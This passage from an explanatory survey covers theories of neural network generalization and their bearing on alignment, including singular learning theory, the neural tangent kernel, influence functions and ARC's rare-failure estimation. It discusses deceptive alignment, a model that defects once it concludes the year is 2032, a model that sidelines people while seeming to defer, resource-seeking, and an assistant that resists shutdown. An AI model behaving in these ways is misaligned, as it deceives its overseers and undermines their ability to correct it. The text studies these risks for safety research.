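Singular learning theory defines precisely what makes a solution "simpler". The statistician Sumio Watanabe has developed it over more than two decades for models that, like neural networks, can compute the same function with many parameter settings. For example, if a ReLU neuron never activates, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing what the network computes. A solution is *degenerate* if its parameters can vary in this way.

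SLT measures a solution's degeneracy by the volume of the surrounding parameter space where the loss is within ε of the solution's loss. For small ε, this volume is proportional to ε^λ (sometimes with a logarithmic factor), and the exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*.

| Loss near the solution | Region with loss at most ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | A segment of length 2√ε | 1/2 |
| 100w² | A segment of length 0.2√ε | 1/2 |
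| w⁴ | A segment of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | A disc of area πε | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ free to vary | A strip whose width is 2√ε | 1/2 |

In a statistical model with d parameters and no degeneracy, λ is d/2. Free directions lower λ, so a network with a billion parameters can have a λ far below half a billion. The first two rows also show that λ differs from sharpness, since multiplying the loss by 100 makes the valley 100 times as sharp but leaves λ unchanged.

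Volume matters because a Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all the parameters. After n training examples, it gives each setting w a weight proportional to its prior weight times e^(−nL(w)), where L is the average loss per example. To find the probability of a whole region, one adds up these weights. The *free energy* of the region is minus the logarithm of the sum, so regions with lower free energy are more probable. To a good approximation when n is large, it is

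n·L + λ·log n,

where L is now the loss at the best point in the region. The first term is the cost of fitting the data badly. The second comes from the fact that only settings within about 1/n of the best loss keep much weight. Their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ·log n.

### Trading accuracy for simplicity

Suppose a network can reach an accurate solution or a simple one. The accurate solution's loss is lower by 0.001, but its λ is higher by 10. Ignoring the smaller terms in the formula, the accurate solution has the lower free energy once 0.001n exceeds 10·log n, which happens at about 117,000 samples.

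| Samples | Penalty on the simple solution, 0.001n | Penalty on the accurate solution, 10·log n | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | Over 10^35 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 100,000 | 100 | 115 | About 4 million to 1 for the simple solution |
| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | About even |
| 200,000 | 200 | 122 | Over 10^33 to 1 for the accurate solution |

Nearly all the probability shifts from one solution to the other over a fairly narrow range of n, which is why SLT researchers borrow the term *phase transition* from physics.

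The earlier arguments for scheming compared models that all fit the training signal perfectly. Here a learner can settle on one solution even though another fits the data better.

### From Watanabe to Timaeus

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, an organization that researches SLT for AI safety, helped bring the theory into alignment research. They and their colleagues hope to infer from the shape of the loss around a network's parameters what the network has learned, and eventually to choose training data that produce the structures they want. Hoogland calls this second aim "patterning".

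To do any of this, they need to measure λ in real networks, where nobody can compute volumes directly. The usual method, from Lau and colleagues, measures how much the loss rises nearby. Suppose one draws points around a trained solution, giving a point with excess loss ε a weight of e^(−kε). If volume grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss of these points is λ/k. With k set to n/log n, this gives the estimate

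λ ≈ (n/log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained parameters).

If n is 100,000 and the loss rises by 0.002 on average, λ is about 17. In practice, researchers draw the points with a noisy form of SGD that starts at the trained parameters and includes a penalty for moving far from them.

*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) describes an experiment on a language model that extends this idea. The researchers disturbed one component of the model at a time, such as an *attention head* (a unit that moves information between positions in the text), and measured the average increase in loss. For each piece of text, they calculated how this increase would change if that type of text became slightly more common in the training data. Hoogland calls these responses *susceptibilities*. They form a large table with a row for each piece of text and a column for each head,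 and a standard matrix decomposition picks out the main patterns.

The leading pattern was nearly uniform. The next separated the heads in the *induction circuit* from the others. This circuit continues repeated sequences. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared in the text and "Harry" appears again, the circuit predicts "Potter". The texts associated with this pattern were mostly repetitions of that kind. Another pattern distinguished heads within the circuit from one another and picked out heads that handle common multi-word sequences.

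The method thus matched parts of the model with the data they respond to, without researchers specifying which heads to look for. But researchers already knew about induction circuits, so the result is more a check on the method than a discovery. Repeating a sequence is also very different from having a goal. For alignment, the method would have to find something like a disposition to deceive, whose location nobody knows beforehand.

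### Simple alternatives to the intended values

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply the trade-off to alignment in *You Are What You Eat*. They point out that nearly all current alignment techniques work by changing the training data. If developers did this perfectly, writing thousands of pages of specifications that fit only the intended behaviour, that behaviour would have the lowest possible loss. But it would also have to cover many exceptions and fine moral distinctions, which could give it a high λ. A rougher policy that complies in most situations could have a lower λ, and with limited data, training might find that policy and stay there.

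Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry particularly about policies that draw on strong patterns in the real world. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and influence, so a model could pick up a habit of seeking them. A model that has learned that it makes better decisions than people might sideline them while appearing to defer to them. They present SLT as a proof of concept for the danger and don't claim to have measured λ for any of these policies.

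The formula supports a narrower worry than this may suggest. Large language models train on trillions of words. If n is ten trillion and each word is treated as an independent sample, a solution whose λ is lower by a million is favored only if its loss is higher by less than about 0.000003. A policy that often goes wrong in training would raise the loss by more than that. One that goes wrong only in very rare situations might not, and one that never goes wrong in training would not raise the loss at all, so the simpler solution would be favored however much data there is. More data of the same kind would therefore probably remove crude misalignment but leave misalignment that shows up only in unusual circumstances.

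Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller. With 6,000 examples, a difference of 10 in λ outweighs a loss difference of up to about 0.015. But fine-tuning starts from a trained model rather than a broad prior over parameters, so the formula may not apply in this simple form.

It is an open question whether the intended behaviour has the higher λ. If Carlsmith is right that an aligned model needs only a pointer to concepts it already has, the difference in λ could be small.

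### Whether SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner

Hoogland et al. acknowledge the objection that nobody trains large networks by Bayesian inference. They derive predictions for an ideal Bayesian learner and then check them on networks trained with SGD. This approach has some support from Mingard et al., who found that SGD reaches a given function about as often as random sampling does.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues rely more on work by Carroll and others, who trained transformers to infer a linear relationship from examples in their input. SGD first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ and later settled on a memorized one with a higher λ. A Bayesian learner would switch solutions in the same order as it received more data, though here the number of training steps grew instead. This is a good result for the theory but a less helpful model of the alignment problem, because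 the simple solution generalized and further training led away from it.

The edge of stability gives a specific example of the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. A larger step size steers gradient descent towards flatter regions, but the free energy doesn't depend on step size. Two training runs with different step sizes can therefore end in different places even though SLT gives the same prediction for both. To describe SGD itself, the theory would have to include the optimizer's settings.

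### Whether low λ explains generalization

Joar Skalse, a coauthor of Mingard and colleagues' 2020 study, argued in a 2023 forum post that SLT doesn't explain why neural networks generalize, because the free-energy formula applies to badly designed models as well as good ones. One could build a model in which useless functions have large volumes and useful ones have small volumes, and a Bayesian learner would then favour the useless functions until it had enough data to outweigh that preference. To explain why real networks do well, one has to show that their low-λ functions are the ones that suit real data. Sterkenburg and colleagues made a similar point about simplicity in general.

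Hoogland's 2025 talk gives a partial answer. In his view, λ is low when a network has learned a compact algorithm, much as a short program is simpler than a long one. He thinks such algorithms do well on real data because the world has a lot of structure. The neuron that never activates shows how using fewer parts lowers λ, but this single mechanism doesn't establish that λ ranks whole algorithms by anything like program length.

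Hoogland said only that SLT "solves in quotes" the problem of generalization for Bayesian learners, when new examples come from the same source as the training data and there is enough data. In that setting, the expected error above the best achievable is about λ/n, while the classical formula has half the number of parameters in place of λ. Susceptibilities extend this to small changes in the data. For large changes, which matter most for alignment, he suggested calculating further correction terms and hoping that only a few are needed. A model that behaves well until it sees a chance to defect is a hard case for this approach, since a small change in its input could produce a completely different response.

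### Cost and competing approaches

Estimating λ also takes a lot of computation, because each estimate requires many sampling steps and each step requires a gradient, as in training. Tracking λ through training means repeating the estimate at many points. Hoogland said in 2025 that his group had confirmed the link between data and the stages of learning in small language models and was moving on to larger ones. He also argued that concentrating on the transitions between stages can save effort, because there are far fewer transitions than possible end states. This will help only if the transitions in large models remain distinct enough to find.

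Simon and colleagues, who come from mainstream theory, think SLT researchers share their goal but use different tools, and expect both groups to benefit from exchanging them. AISI has also shown interest. Sceptics within AI safety doubt that this depth of understanding is necessary, or that it can be reached in time. Some would rather put the effort into safeguards around deployed models.

In reply, both Hoogland and the position paper cite the history of the steam engine. Engineers improved it by trial and error until higher pressures made explosions more dangerous, and the theory that explained its limits came later. According to Hoogland, a boiler explosion at Norwich in 1817 killed ten people and led Parliament to set up a committee. The example supports his case less than he suggests, because the committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, which engineers could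 adopt at once, decades before thermodynamics could help them.

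## The neural tangent kernel: a precise prior that says little about goals

Singular learning theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, so researchers have to check separately whether SGD behaves like one. For extremely wide networks, theorists can write down the function that gradient descent itself reaches. The formula uses the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which measures how much training on one input changes the network's output on another. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the NTK and proved the main results in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018).

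### From gradients to a kernel

Write f(x, θ) for the network's output on input x with parameters θ. If training moves the parameters only a little from their initial values θ₀, then

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f lists how fast the output changes as each parameter changes. The right-hand side can still be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in θ. Training therefore becomes linear regression, with the entries of ∇f(x, θ₀) as the features of x. There is one feature for each parameter, and the features stay the same throughout training because θ₀ does.

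Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. If the network's output on training example xᵢ is too high by eᵢ, a step of gradient descent on that example changes the parameters by −ηeᵢ∇f(xᵢ, θ₀). The output on any other input x then changes by −ηeᵢK(x, xᵢ), where

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x, θ₀)·∇f(x′, θ₀).

This K is the NTK. Correcting an error on one image also changes the output on another if their gradients are nearly parallel, but leaves that output unchanged if the gradients are perpendicular.

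Training to the end gives *kernel regression*. For a network whose output starts at zero, the final function is

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y,

where X stands for all the training inputs and y for their labels. With a single training example, this is just y₁K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁). If the kernel between x and x₁ is half as large as the kernel between x₁ and itself, the network gives x half of x₁'s label.

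All this depends on the parameters staying close to θ₀, and a wide network can learn with smaller changes to each parameter. An example is the toy network f(x) = (1/√n)Σaᵢbᵢx, with n hidden units. Its kernel is the average of aᵢ² + bᵢ², times xx′. With one unit and a = b = 1, the network computes x and the kernel is 2xx′. To learn 4x, both weights might grow to 2, which would make the kernel 8xx′, four times as large. With 10,000 units and weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, the kernel is again about 2xx′. But now increasing each weight by about 1.5% of the other weight in its unit adds 3x to the output, and the kernel changes by well under 1%.

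Jacot and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in deep, fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide one after another. At initialization the kernel approaches a fixed limit that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the spread of the initial weights, and it then stays constant during training. They also measured the kernel in finite networks. After 200 training steps, it had grown noticeably in a network with 500 units per layer but had hardly changed in one with 10,000.

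### Fast and slow modes

With a constant kernel, one can also calculate how quickly the network learns each part of its task. The errors on all the training examples form a vector e. For very small steps at unit learning rate, e changes at the rate −Ke, where K is the matrix of kernel values between training examples. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K only rescales, by a factor λ. The part of the error with that pattern shrinks as exp(−λt), where t is training time, independently of the rest.

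Suppose one pattern has eigenvalue 10 and another has eigenvalue 0.1. Reducing the error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ by 99% takes time (ln 100)/λ, which is about 0.46 for the first pattern and 46 for the second. When 99% of the first error is gone, over 95% of the second remains.

Real data can have similar gaps. For a batch of 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues estimated the largest eigenvalue at 0.0457 and the next at 0.00108, so reducing the error a hundredfold would take about 101 units of time for the first pattern and 4,260 for the second. The first pattern was almost the same for every image, so a very wide network gets the average label right long before it can tell digits apart. Jacot and colleagues saw these differences in speed as a reason to stop training early, since the slowest patterns tend to be the noisiest.

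The eigenvalues also define a prior over functions. Averaged over random initial weights, an infinitely wide network ends up at the best guess of a Bayesian whose prior is Gaussian with covariance K. Under this prior, the log probability density of a set of labels y is, up to a constant,

−½ Σ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ,

where the vᵢ are the eigenvectors, each of length one. A label pattern of length one along the eigenvector with λ = 10 contributes −0.05, while one along the eigenvector with λ = 0.1 contributes −5, so the first is about 140 times as probable. Unlike the bound on simplicity bias, this formula has no constants to fit, so anyone with the inputs and the architecture can compute it.

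### Whether the kernel can learn features

By May 2021, the forum user interstice, who had written about the theory before, had warned alignment researchers not to rely on it too much. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* argues that the theory leaves out *feature learning*, in which neurons come to represent things such as curves, elements of grammar or cats. (GP stands for Gaussian process, the kind of model that Mingard and colleagues used to approximate very wide networks with random weights.) In the NTK limit, the output changes because an enormous number of neurons each change by a vanishing amount, so no individual neuron starts to respond to anything new. If the trained network has a neuron that detects cars, it must have had one by chance before training.

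Real networks do develop such neurons, and developers rely on them when they train a network on one task and then fine-tune it on another with less data. For this reason, interstice doubted that the match Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and random sampling would extend to difficult tasks.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, eventually accepted the proof but not this reading of it. He pointed out that a feature could be a combination of many neurons, so tiny changes might add up to something useful. Jacot and colleagues had made a related remark, that each neuron's change shrinks with width but the collective change remains significant. In response, interstice conceded that some combinations do change, and that it was too strong to say the NTK can't transfer knowledge between tasks. But the transfer is very limited. If both tasks involve eyes, for example, the eyes also have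 to predict the output in the same way. If the second task reverses the labels, what the network learned on the first makes it perform worse on the second.

Experiments did more to change Wentworth's mind. A study that interstice found compared ordinary training with the solution the kernel gives for the same finite network. The kernel solution was less accurate by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on part of ImageNet. The gap was smaller for much wider networks but didn't disappear. Wentworth said this moved him moderately towards the view that the NTK doesn't learn features.

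We would expect the gap to grow if feature learning matters more on harder tasks, but this growth doesn't prove that missing features are the cause. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) attributes at least part of the NTK's poor performance to its reliance on SGD, a weak optimizer, and reports that an infinite-width model based on Adam-like training closes the gap. Some other ways of taking the width to infinity keep feature learning, and interstice recommended one of them.

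### An exact prior with no word for deception

Wentworth later supervised the work behind *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, the 2022 post that began with CoinRun. The post's main interest was the prior. It suggested listing several possible sets of outputs on new inputs, computing the joint probability of each set and the training labels, and predicting that the network will produce the most probable set.

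Their verdict on what this tells us about alignment was "Unfortunately, not too much." They had computed the kernel's eigenfunctions for a small network with evenly spaced inputs on a line, and all the later ones were sine waves. They saw no way to express an abstract property, such as whether a network is deceptive, in terms of sine waves. Still, they hoped someone might one day use the theory to prove, for example, that a network is very unlikely to learn a tree search.

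In the comments, Wentworth's students and a reader worked out that the sine waves probably come from a symmetry of the kernel and don't depend on the labels. Other inputs might therefore give more meaningful eigenfunctions, but even these would only assign an output to each input, while deception concerns the reason for an output. If someone could specify an input on which a very wide network might defect, we could in principle use the kernel to predict what the network would do, but not whether it would do so because of a long-term goal. A network in this regime would also have little room to develop such a goal, since its individual neurons still compute what they did at random initialization.

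The authors had trouble even with a simple test of the prior. One of them trained a network on five data points, then used the kernel to calculate how probable different values were at other points. At one of these, the most probable value was around 3, although the trained network had no spike there. In the infinite-width limit, the most probable value equals the network's average prediction, so either the calculation was wrong or the network was too far from the limit. The author admitted being deeply confused by the results.

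Feature learning came up again in the comments on this post, where one commenter, evidently interstice, objected that the NTK can't account for it. The other participant didn't see why a theory of generalization should have to. They argued that if we knew a prior for which Bayesian updating gave the same answers as a real network, the theory would be useful even if nothing in it corresponded to neurons. They noted that Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian learner that considers every possible program, doesn't learn features either. They also suggested that finite networks might outperform the NTK just because their prior is slightly better.

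interstice replied that dog-nose detectors probably help a network to recognize dogs. Pretraining on a related task helps only if a network learns useful features, and it would be a strange coincidence if those features did nothing for the original task. Any prior that matched real networks would therefore have to explain feature learning, at least implicitly.

The correct prior would be enough to predict a network's outputs, but nobody has that prior for a realistic network. Alignment researchers also want to study the inside of models, and for that they need a theory of what the internal parts represent.

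Even a theory with feature learning might not be enough. In *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*, Göring, London and colleagues agree that networks can outperform kernel methods by orders of magnitude on some tasks because they learn features, but they find that existing theories mostly measure how strongly a network learns features, not how good those features are. Mingard is a coauthor, although his earlier results suggested that a fixed kernel could account for much of what SGD does.

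### Tracing outputs to training data

Researchers have found the kernel more useful in practice when they compute it after training. One application is *data attribution*, which means identifying the training examples responsible for a particular output. The most reliable method is to retrain the network on many different subsets of the data, but this can take tens of thousands of training runs.

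*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of that retraining with a linear approximation. The name stands for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel", where the "after kernel" is the kernel of the trained network. For a classifier, the method has five steps.

1. Linearize the network around its final parameters. This turns it into logistic regression, with the gradients as inputs.
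2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which compresses millions of numbers into a few thousand but roughly preserves the dot products that make up the kernel.
3. Apply a standard formula for logistic regression to estimate how removing each training example would change the output.
4. Average the results over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data.
5. Shrink all the scores towards zero and discard the smallest.

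To test the scores, Park and colleagues trained networks on 100 random halves of the training data and checked whether TRAK predicted how the outputs would vary. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was about 0.36 when TRAK used 100 trained models, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Across their experiments, TRAK performed about as well as the best retraining method with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation.

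They also fine-tuned a language model with 300 million parameters on short texts that stated facts, then tried to find the texts from which it had learned each fact. An ordinary text-search method was better than TRAK at finding texts that stated the fact, scoring 0.77 to TRAK's 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But removing TRAK's choices and retraining the model cut accuracy by 34%, compared with 10% for the search method's choices and 12% for the texts that actually stated the facts. One possible explanation is that the model combines facts. For example, it could work out which country has the largest pyramid from one text that puts the pyramid in Giza and another that puts Giza in Egypt.

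This distinction matters for alignment because the data that cause a behaviour may not resemble it. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained on bad medical advice gives harmful answers on other subjects, and searching the training data for statements like those answers wouldn't find the medical advice. Park and colleagues had more ordinary uses in mind, such as debugging models and finding mislabeled data.

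### Influence functions on language models

TRAK is closely related to *influence functions*, a method from 1970s statistics that estimates the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight. Apart from a minus sign, the effect of example zᵢ on the output for z is

∇f(z)·H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ),

where H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. If the loss were the squared error and H were the identity matrix, this would be the error on zᵢ times K(z, zᵢ), just as in the derivation of the NTK. Including H⁻¹ accounts for the other training examples, which resist some changes to the parameters more than others. Park and colleagues point out that one can derive their formula for a single model from influence functions, using a common approximation to H.

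Influence functions are decades older than the NTK, so their use in alignment research isn't evidence that Jacot and colleagues' theorems carried over. The two share some mathematics because both linearize a model.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest networks in earlier work had about 300 million. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger was a coauthor. The main obstacle was the size of H, which has a row and a column for every parameter. The team approximated H with a method called EK-FAC, which builds it from much smaller matrices, and got estimates about as accurate as those from slower methods.

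"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" is meant to help distinguish between different explanations of the same output. In one example, an AI assistant refuses to consent to a shutdown, saying that it enjoys living and learning. A model that begs not to be shut down might be repeating its training data or drawing on a detailed model of the world. In the extreme case, it might be deceptively aligned, though the paper describes this as very unlikely for the models of the time.

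For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts shared short phrases with the assistant's answer but had little to do with its meaning. One was a news report about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another influential text was about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

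So the larger model wasn't simply copying phrases. The results are consistent with it imitating characters who want to live, but it could also have picked up such a goal of its own from the same stories.

Grosse and colleagues also list several serious limitations. For neural networks, influence functions poorly predict the effect of retraining on different data. They describe small changes around the trained parameters, so Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits. The assistant in the shutdown example was a fine-tuned model, but the calculations used pretrained models and covered only some of the layers and a fraction of the training data.

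Other researchers have since used the method. *Usable XAI* (2024) applies it to open models with up to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 5,000 scientific abstracts. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) addresses the gap between pretraining and fine-tuning. It also gives some support to Grosse and colleagues' decision to leave out the attention layers, because in a small language model these layers had 25% of the parameters studied but accounted for only 14.5% of the total influence.

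### Looking for features in the trained kernel

In October 2025, Jennifer Lin proposed using the kernel for interpretability. Her forum post, *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK*, accompanied a paper, *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025), and linked to earlier forum posts on the theory, including interstice's and the 2022 distillation. The *empirical NTK* is the kernel of an actual finite network. Lin computes it at the end of training, when the network's gradients reflect whatever it has learned, so the argument that a fixed kernel can't learn features doesn't apply.

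Lin computes the kernel on a set of inputs and finds the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns every input a number. If the numbers are high for inputs that have some property and low for the others, the eigenvector may correspond to a feature the network uses.

She first tried this on networks whose features researchers already knew. One had learned to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 29, using sine and cosine waves. The kernel's large eigenvalues came in two blocks of 56. The first block matched waves in a and b separately, and the second matched waves in a + b and a − b. The first block scored 27.5 for waves in a, and the second scored 26.5 for waves in a + b, where a perfect match is 28 and random directions score about 1.8.

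Only the second block is good evidence that the method detects learned features. The first block was already present before training because of how the network encodes its inputs. The second block's match with the waves in a + b grew during training, fastest around the time the network began to generalize.

The post named transformers as the next step, and a later version of the paper includes two. One is Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google. Lin labelled 1,024 short passages from a collection of simple stories by the grammar of the word the model predicted next, such as whether it was a noun or a past-tense verb. The best eigenvector identified 13 of the 14 grammatical properties better than the best direction from principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main patterns in a network's activations. For nouns, the eigenvector scored 0.994 and the principal component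 analysis direction scored 0.964, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These results are encouraging for so little data, but most of the margins are modest. The kernel may also have an advantage, because the labels describe the word the model is about to output and the kernel comes from the gradients of those outputs. Lin acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational, since she hasn't shown that changing a network along these directions would change its behaviour.

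Memory is another limit. The full kernel for N inputs and O outputs is a matrix with N × O rows and as many columns (Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland, 2023, *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*). For the 50,000 training images and ten classes of CIFAR-10, that is 250 billion entries, or about a terabyte. Lin avoids storing the matrix by using an algorithm that finds only the leading eigenvectors.

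### Why the tool travelled further than the theorem

Jacot and colleagues' theorems apply only when the kernel is nearly constant, which excludes most of the networks that worry alignment researchers. TRAK and Lin's method need only computable gradients. Park and colleagues cite NTK research as a reason to expect their linear approximation to work, but they tested it by retraining. Lin acknowledges using the kernel far outside the theory's conditions, and checks her results against features that researchers can identify independently. A method that passes such tests can be useful even if no theorem explains why it works.

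The original theory predicts what a very wide network will learn before anyone trains it, and arguments about scheming need that kind of prediction. Tools that take the kernel from a trained network, however, can only analyze a network that already exists. Researchers also have to specify what to look for. To study deception with influence functions, they would first need an example of a deceptive output. Lin's method can produce directions without any labels, but to recognize one of them as deception, researchers would still need cases in which they knew whether the model was deceiving anyone.

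## Wide-network limits and estimating behaviour from weights

The neural tangent kernel stays constant in very wide networks because of how theorists scale the initial weights and the learning rate as the width grows. Under other scalings, a network still learns features no matter how wide it is.

One change to the toy network from the previous section, f(x) = (1/√n)Σaᵢbᵢx, shows this. Hidden unit i computes the feature bᵢx, and aᵢ is its weight in the output. With 10,000 units, each weight had to change by only about 1.5% of the other weight in its unit to add 3x to the output. If we replace 1/√n with 1/n, each unit contributes a hundredth as much, so each weight has to change by about 150% of the other one. The features then change a great deal and the kernel more than triples, at any large width. These larger changes require a learning rate n times as large as before.

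Greg Yang and Edward Hu proved that, within a broad family of such scaling choices, a network that trains stably and learns anything in the infinite-width limit either behaves like kernel regression or learns features, but never both. Their *maximal update parameterization*, or μP, lets the features in every layer change as much as possible without the network's internal signals growing without bound as it gets wider.

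### Tuning small models to train large ones

When a deep network is trained with the optimizer Adam, μP makes the learning rate of the hidden layers inversely proportional to the width. It does this because Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If a neuron has n inputs of size 1 and all the weight changes push its signal in the same direction, the signal moves by about ηn in one step. With η = 0.001, that is about 0.26 at width 256 but 8.2 at width 8,192, which could easily make training fail. μP divides the learning rate by 32 for the wider network, so its signals again move by about 0.26.

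Since a step has much the same effect at every width, developers can find the best learning rate on a small model and rescale it for a large one. In 2022, Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training run. The chip company Cerebras later used μP for some of its open language models.

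Alignment researchers have made almost no use of the feature-learning limit that μP gives. The suggestion by interstice to replace the NTK with such a limit doesn't seem to have led to any argument about goals or deception. This isn't very surprising, because μP guarantees that features will change during training, which is enough for choosing a learning rate, but predicting goals would also require specifying which features the network ends up with.

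### Corrections at finite width

In their 2022 book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin worked out how real networks, which have finite width, differ from the infinite-width limit. They fix the inputs and treat the weights as random. The signals that reach the neurons then have a Gaussian distribution if the network is infinitely wide, with covariances that can be computed layer by layer, but only a nearly Gaussian one if its width is finite.

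In a ReLU network of width n, drawing the weights from a Gaussian with variance 2/n keeps the signals about the same size from layer to layer. Given the outputs of one layer, each signal in the next is exactly Gaussian, with a variance equal to twice the average squared output. But that average varies between draws of the weights, typically by about √(5/n) of its value, which is 14% at width 256 and 2% at width 10,000. All the neurons in the next layer share this variation, so their signals aren't quite independent. Each signal also isn't quite Gaussian, because across draws it is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances.

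Roberts, Yaida and Hanin describe these departures as a series in powers of 1/n, much as physicists correct a simple theory to account for weak interactions. The first correction slightly changes the covariances and adds a term that links four signals at a time. Each further layer adds variation, so the size of the departures depends on the ratio of depth to width.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

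*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) builds on this expansion to study a conjecture from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded. ARC conjectures that when a random computation has an extremely unlikely property, the property has a short explanation that a computer can check quickly.

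The original version of the conjecture is about random reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. A circuit has the relevant property if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, about a thousand of them would also end in ten zeros, and the chance of there being none would be around e^(−1000). A circuit might still have the property for a simple reason, such as always flipping the last bit. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking procedure that accepts some explanation for every circuit with the property, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

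Dunbar and Aaronson would take a proof of the conjecture as evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure in a system, which would make interpretability feasible. If the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them in AI models too.

They wanted a version for neural networks, in which the unlikely property is that no input from a given set produces an all-negative output. Working out how unlikely this is requires networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Ordinary ReLU networks don't meet this requirement because ReLU outputs are never negative and so share a positive average. Two unrelated inputs start with a correlation of 0, but it rises to about 0.32 after one layer of ReLUs, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Subtracting the average, about 0.4, from every ReLU output keeps unrelated inputs uncorrelated,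 and reduces a correlation of 0.5 to 0.43 after one layer and eventually to zero.

Dunbar and Aaronson prove that, with suitably scaled weights, a network's outputs on different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on standard normal inputs. This fits the finding by Teney and colleagues that random ReLU networks favour simple functions, since a network that gives similar outputs for unrelated inputs computes a fairly simple function.

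The proof ignores effects of order 1/n², and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with depth. It also leaves the conjecture itself open. Still, Dunbar and Aaronson apply a theorem from mainstream theory to an alignment problem, which alignment researchers rarely do.

### Failures too rare to sample

ARC's larger project is to estimate how often a network will do something dangerous without waiting for it to happen. If a system fails each test with probability p, it passes N independent tests with probability (1 − p)^N. When p is one in a million, this probability falls to 0.05 after about 3 million tests, so we need about that many tests without a failure to be 95% confident that p is below one in a million. Even then, the result holds only for inputs like those tested, and a failure that is very rare in testing may become common when circumstances change.

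In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a deceptively aligned model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on its news articles, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit. Hilton, who works at ARC, suggests randomizing the details instead, so that at least a few of the possible inputs would be convincing. An estimator that examines the model's internals would then calculate how likely the model is to defect on such inputs, and developers could select against models with a high estimate.

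Suppose the model defects only if three internal checks all succeed, and each succeeds on one input in a thousand. If the checks are independent, the probability of defection is one in a billion. A few thousand runs are enough to see each check succeed separately, but seeing all three succeed together would take about a billion. The one-in-a-billion estimate depends on the checks being independent, which would have to be justified from the weights.

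In early experiments, looking inside the model didn't help as much as ARC had hoped. Hilton's team tried to estimate the probability that a particular token would be the top choice of a transformer with one to four layers, in cases where that probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their best white-box method split the final activations from each run into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, so that a thousand runs gave a million combinations. This worked better than plain sampling, but the best results came from *importance sampling*, which seeks out inputs likely to trigger the event and then corrects for having done so. Hilton counts importance sampling as a black-box method, though he admits the line is blurry because it uses the model's gradients.

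### Averaging over inputs instead of networks

ARC then turned to a simpler case, networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a fully connected network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) of width n over standard normal inputs, without running it on any of them.

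Wu and colleagues fix a network's weights and average its output over possible inputs, whereas the theory of Roberts, Yaida and Hanin averages over possible weights for fixed inputs. Take a network with one weight, f(x) = w·ReLU(x), and draw w from a standard normal distribution. For any given x, the average output over w is 0. But for a particular network with w = 1.3, the average output over standard normal x is 1.3 × 0.399, or about 0.52.

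The same happens in the larger networks. The weights in the last layer are as likely to be negative as positive, so averaging over networks gives exactly zero for every output. This average is correct for the ensemble but doesn't help predict what a particular network will do. Anyone assessing a real AI system has one set of weights and wants to know how it behaves across many inputs, so Wu and colleagues cite the earlier theory mainly to distinguish their problem from it. They build instead on methods for tracking uncertainty through a network, which go back at least to Frey and Hinton in 1999.

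### Passing a distribution through the network

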